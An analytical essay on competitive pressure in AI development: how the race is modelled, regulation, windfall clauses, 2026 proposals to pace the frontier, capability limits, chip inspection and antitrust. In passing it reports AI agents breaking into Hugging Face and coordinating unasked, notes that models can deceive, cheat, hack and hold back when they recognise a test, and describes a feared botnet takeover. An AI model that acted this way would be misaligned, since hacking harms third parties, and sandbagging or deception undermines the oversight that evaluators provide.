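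AI developers may have a similar shared interest. Gioino argues that Anthropic's warnings reassure engineers, investors and business customers, but suggest to everyone else that all AI is dangerous. A serious accident at one company could therefore cost the others sales. But a developer can use its best model to help build the next one, so a lead in AI can grow in a way that an airline's can't. Aviation has also learned from thousands of accidents that each killed a limited number of people. AI developers can't rely on learning that way, because their worst accident could be a global catastrophe.

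### Whether governments undercut each other

Governments also choose whether to lower a standard to attract business, and researchers have studied governments for longer than they have studied AI companies. A state that raises its standard alone can lose business. In 1913 Governor Woodrow Wilson tightened New Jersey's lax company law, and much of the state's business of chartering companies moved to Delaware.

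The evidence of undercutting is strongest for taxes. Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano (2008) studied 21 rich countries from 1982 to 1999 and found that when other countries cut their corporate tax rates by an average of 1 percentage point, a country cut its own by about 0.7 points. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013) compared labour standards in more than 100 countries over 18 years and found that countries tended to weaken theirs when others did. The pattern was clearer in how countries treated workers in practice than in their written laws.

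Competition between states can tighten environmental regulation as well as loosen it. Konisky (2007) examined how American states enforced three federal pollution programmes between 1985 and 2000, and found that they followed competing states towards both stricter and weaker enforcement. Federal law allows California to set stricter limits on car exhaust than the national ones and lets other states copy them, and more than a dozen have done so. Carmakers could hardly give up such a large market, and once they had designed cleaner cars for California, selling them elsewhere cost less.

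Tax rates may fall further because they are easy to compare and greatly affect profits, while many safety rules add little to a company's costs. The labour findings are more worrying for AI because a developer, like a government, can keep its published rules while quietly doing less to carry them out.

### Sharing an extraordinary profit

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which companies would promise a large share of any extraordinary profits to good causes. They originally wanted to spread the benefits more fairly, but the clause could also make a race safer by making it worth less to win.

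*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds the promise to the 2013 race model. Let τ be the share of the prize that companies pledge, and d how much less they value a donated dollar than one they keep, so d is 0.3 if they value a donated dollar at 70 cents. The clause reduces enmity from e to e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd). With d at 0.3, pledging half the prize would lower an enmity of 0.5 to about 0.29. If companies pledge everything, the same causes receive the prize whoever wins, so enmity falls to zero and no company has a reason to cut safety.

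The table uses the paper's formulas for the case where all the companies know each other's capabilities during the race, with an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2.

| | Two companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster with no clause | 23% | 45% |
| Chance of disaster with half pledged, if a donated dollar is worth 70 cents | 14% | 30% |
| Chance of disaster with everything pledged | 0% | 0% |
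| Least a donated dollar can be worth for companies to pledge everything | 58 cents | 33 cents |

Companies are more willing to accept the clause when the race is more dangerous, because they have more to gain from avoiding a disaster. The clause would take effect only if every competitor signed it, so none would have to give up its winnings alone. The paper also finds that companies would rarely want to leave the agreement after learning who was ahead.

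The weak point is how much shareholders value a donated dollar. They may care only about their own returns, so even 33 cents is a lot to expect. As with Tan's prize-sharing, the winner might also be powerful enough to break the promise. Because the clause covers only extraordinary profits, companies would still have good reason to rush to win ordinary customers.

### What a legal minimum changes

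A law can make rushing less profitable for every competitor at once. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start, where being fast was always worth 1 more, an expected fine of more than 1 would make caution the better choice for both. The law also protects a careful developer, because its rivals are less likely to overtake it by skipping precautions. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute blames the companies for not asking for such a law sooner. He told Axios that if they had pushed to make their voluntary commitments law, "the race dynamic might not have escalated" (quoted by Atlas Daily).

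The European Union has the broadest powers of this kind. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

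Suppose a developer with a turnover of €50 billion could earn an extra €300 million by skipping some required tests and launching two months early. The maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, so the developer would lose money on average if the chance of paying it were above 20 percent. If the Commission imposed only a third of the maximum, that threshold would rise to 60 percent. Losing access to the European market could cost far more than either fine, so the power to withdraw a model may be the stronger deterrent.

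Whether a company expects to be caught depends on what the Commission can see. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. A developer can also keep a product out of Europe. Meta said in 2024 that it would do this with its next models that handle images as well as text, citing unpredictable regulation. Withholding a product protects Europeans from some of the direct risks of using it, but not from an accident that begins in an American data centre.

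## Attempts to slow down together

The European Union's rules don't limit how fast a company can develop its next model in private. In 2026 the heads of several frontier developers asked for such limits. Earlier, in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading developer agreed.

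### From Davos to the September essay

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei both said they would prefer a slower pace if others slowed down too. Amodei saw foreign rivals as the obstacle. He said that if the United States stopped selling them chips, the competition would be between himself and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could work it out. Neither man proposed terms for a slowdown, and their companies announced no change of plans.

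In *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees from across the AI industry asked the US government on July 28 to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI research. They left open whether those tools should be used. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, but the statement did not commit any company to anything.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. Common knowledge could help in a coordination game but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

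In the following weeks, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). But it also released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and three days later it announced that it had built an "automated research intern". The same day, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

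In *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together with a fanatical devotion nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

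Amodei thought the 2023 letter had come too early, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so there is much more to study. He believes an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators permanent access to its systems. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevented such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which would also be used to verify the other two.

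Altman, Musk and Google's leaders agreed with Amodei within a day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The US government was less enthusiastic. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed a moratorium and said safety was the companies' responsibility. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told Amodei to go ahead and stop pretending to need anyone's permission. Sacks did not address the reason for asking, which is that a company that slows down alone may fall behind. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but unlikely to do it quickly.

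### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump signed a safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the heads of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the accord's terms almost in full. Each company must monitor its models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and must ensure that they don't break into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor must both check that these controls work. A committee of independent board members receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

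None of this limits speed, which is why Gan found that the Accord would not slow the race. Enforcement is also weak, because each company picks its own auditor and the auditor's findings go to the company's board. The agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories said only that it might make sense to turn the measures into law one day.

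Amodei told reporters that the Accord was "a start", while Sacks treated it as the whole solution (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The newspaper also cites a poll from that month in which 55 percent of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development.

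Anthropic soon went further than the Accord required. In October it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which outsiders could not have measured from public releases.

### The November proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) turned his general plan into an outline for legislation. He still opposes a general pause because he thinks developers can build powerful AI safely and a pause would let authoritarian states build it first. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) describes the outline in detail. Developers would have to assess the risks of every frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally. A government agency, or testers it licensed, would examine models for dangerous abilities and could block a release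 or even a training run. Evaluators would work inside each company, as bank examiners do at banks.

The other two measures concern speed. Developers could not use a new frontier model to help build its successors until a waiting period had passed. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency would also stop developers from going beyond certain levels of capability until their safeguards were good enough. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain open to lawsuits even if they follow the rules.

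These rules would bind every developer they covered, including those that didn't agree to them, but Congress hasn't passed them. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing AI legislation, though it would need Trump's signature.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's piece appeared. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI developers to agree on a limit to how far superintelligence may surpass people, and to raise it only when their safeguards are ready. Parekh points out that they name no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement.

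*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the essay, calls OpenAI's principle a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a developer that followed the principle would sometimes have to wait. But without a numerical threshold or an outside judge, each developer would decide for itself when its safeguards were ready, as it already does under its own safety framework.

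### Whether anyone slowed down

Anthropic has made the clearest change. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Amodei said the delay had freed staff for security work, and that they had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in internal systems.

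Anthropic also adopted a waiting period, but only 14 days long. If the next model needs 60 days of research at the current speed, and the newest model makes that research 25 percent faster, researchers who could use the newest model immediately would finish in 48 days. A 14-day wait would add less than three days, while with a 60-day wait they would need the full 60 days. If the newest model doubled their speed, they would finish in 30 days with no wait, 37 days with a 14-day wait and 60 days with a 60-day wait. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

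OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September and postponed its stock-market listing. Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". But on the day of the Accord it launched a range of more independent AI products. It was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so postponing the listing may not slow its research.

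Google and Anthropic both released new models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Mythos 5.2, in the two months after Amodei's September essay, though they had probably done most of the work before it. The big technology companies' spending forecasts show no slowdown either, since late deliveries caused the only recent cut. But data centres take years to plan, so spending would be one of the last things to change.

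Investors' reactions so far don't settle whether slowing down is too expensive. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that AI shares fell in the week after the September essay. But Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on November 30, the day it announced its delay. Many other things can move a share price in a day, and Anthropic's had fallen below its initial price the week before.

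### Deciding what to limit

Any agreement on pace must limit something measurable, and computing power is the obvious choice because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity. In September Amodei suggested limiting the computing power that developers spend on capability research. But better methods get more from the same chips. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that training methods become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, after two years a developer with fixed computing power could train a model that would have required 36 times as much computing power at the start.

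Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, added to this doubt on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that better algorithms have produced most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California's law on frontier models applies only to models trained with more operations than that, so it may miss many of the models it was meant to cover.

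Amodei now prefers limits on capability. A developer could then advance as fast as it liked provided its safeguards kept up, which would give it a reason to invest in them. But capability is harder to measure than computing power. A model may score below its true ability because the testers chose the wrong tasks, or because it recognises the test and holds back. Anthropic has had to revise its threshold for automated research twice in one year.

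OpenAI has suggested a measure called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. A model choosing among four equally likely words each time would have the same perplexity. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

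Perplexity is easy to calculate and changes smoothly as models improve, but it is a poor guide to how a model compares with people. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people predicted text worse than even fairly small language models, which were much less capable than people at most other work. Training by trial and error can make a model much better at programming or hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A perplexity limit would therefore also need tests of particular skills.

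### Looking for hidden progress

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress weakens restraint. Evaluators inside each company are meant to expose that progress. They could see which models were in training, how staff used them and whether the company was actually observing a waiting period.

An evaluator that can only report a problem depends on somebody else to act. Examiners from the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, had legal authority over Silicon Valley Bank and identified weaknesses there well before it failed in March 2023. Even so, the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they hadn't done enough to make the bank fix them. METR doesn't have that legal authority at Anthropic, where it works because the company invited it.

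Inspectors could also check the chips, which would be more useful between countries that won't let foreigners work inside their companies. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to explain those records, and inspectors would compare the two. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

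Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a hidden training run used 10 percent of a country's chips, a random check of 50 would include at least one chip from the run 99.5 percent of the time. If the run used only 1 percent, the chance would fall to about 39 percent, and inspectors would need to check about 300 chips to raise it to 95 percent. Sampling works best against large secret projects and would be much less likely to catch a small team that found a better training method in a few modest experiments.

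### Newcomers and cheats

An agreement among today's leaders also has to deal with companies that haven't signed it. Microsoft didn't sign the Accord with the original six, and no Chinese developer did. Moonshot's open-weight models are only a few months behind, and anyone with enough chips can develop them further. A law with capability thresholds would handle newcomers better than a list of signatories, since it would apply to any company in the country whose model reached a threshold.

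Companies must also stand to lose more than they gain by breaking an agreement. Under Amodei's proposal, an agency could stop a training run, which would hurt a developer much more than a bad report. He wants a defined administrative process for such decisions, so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret. In a purely voluntary agreement, the main penalty is that the other companies start racing again. That would also bring back the danger they were all trying to avoid, so a company might doubt that its rivals would do it.

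### The antitrust problem

American companies also risk breaking the law if they agree to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and rivals that agree to delay better products restrict what their customers can buy.

Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, a version of the claim that competition erodes safety. The Court replied that antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and that only Congress can make exceptions. Regulators have also seen companies cooperate to hold back protective measures. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint programme to delay pollution controls,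 and the carmakers settled.

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that the subscribers claim company leaders' public support for slowing down amounts to an illegal agreement. They will have to show that the companies made an agreement, since rivals can hold the same opinion without one. The law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for new rules.

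Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Both may be right, since companies can usually share test methods and accident reports without much legal risk, but a deal on release dates or the speed of research would probably need legal protection. Saunders writes that Congress had already drafted the antitrust bill the companies wanted. In mid-September, however, House leaders were giving floor time to a different bill, about who pays for electrical equipment.

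Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law for safety cooperation, but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could let companies use safety meetings to fix prices or exclude a competitor. With guidance, companies would know what the government considers legal, but customers could still sue them. Amodei's November proposals would avoid much of the problem because an agency would set the limits, so the companies wouldn't need to agree on them among themselves.

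### Who would gain from a slowdown

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the man calling for a slower race runs the company that is winning it. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom and wants regulation to change them, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports a broader charge from Sacks, who called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

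Whether slowing down protects the leaders depends on the rule. Suppose a leader is three months ahead and a law makes every developer advance at half speed. The follower now needs six months to reach the leader's present position, so the leader's advantage lasts twice as long. But if the law requires the leader to stop at a capability threshold until the leader's safeguards are ready, the follower can keep advancing and close the gap. So the charge that a slowdown protects the leaders fits equal speed limits better than the thresholds Amodei now prefers.

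The cost of obeying the rules could still favour large companies. A $20 million audit is trivial for a developer with revenue of $50 billion but takes a fifth of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by applying the rules only to the most capable models, since few small companies train them. But it would remain serious for a newcomer with near-frontier models and few customers.

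Critics also point out that the companies kept accelerating while they called for restraint. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying their lobbyists to do the opposite. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, whose administration has resisted binding rules. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argued that a company can race and still want a rule against racing, but this doesn't explain why a company would lobby against such a rule. A company's lobbying in 2027 will be better evidence of its sincerity than its releases in autumn 2026.

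The Trump administration's main objection is that foreign rivals would gain. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said on September 8. If the best Chinese models are three months behind and American companies halve their speed while Chinese ones don't, the Chinese companies will catch up in six months. Catching up would take longer if the Chinese companies ran short of chips, or if Arbel and Tokson are right that they learn from American releases. Amodei's answer is to keep the limits on chip exports, though China sees those limits as a reason to distrust the whole proposal.

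The length of a slowdown matters too. In early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best public models by 93 days, more than twice as long as Anthropic's six-week delay. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for is several times as long as that gap, so if American companies slowed down alone for that long, they would have to expect Chinese developers to catch up.
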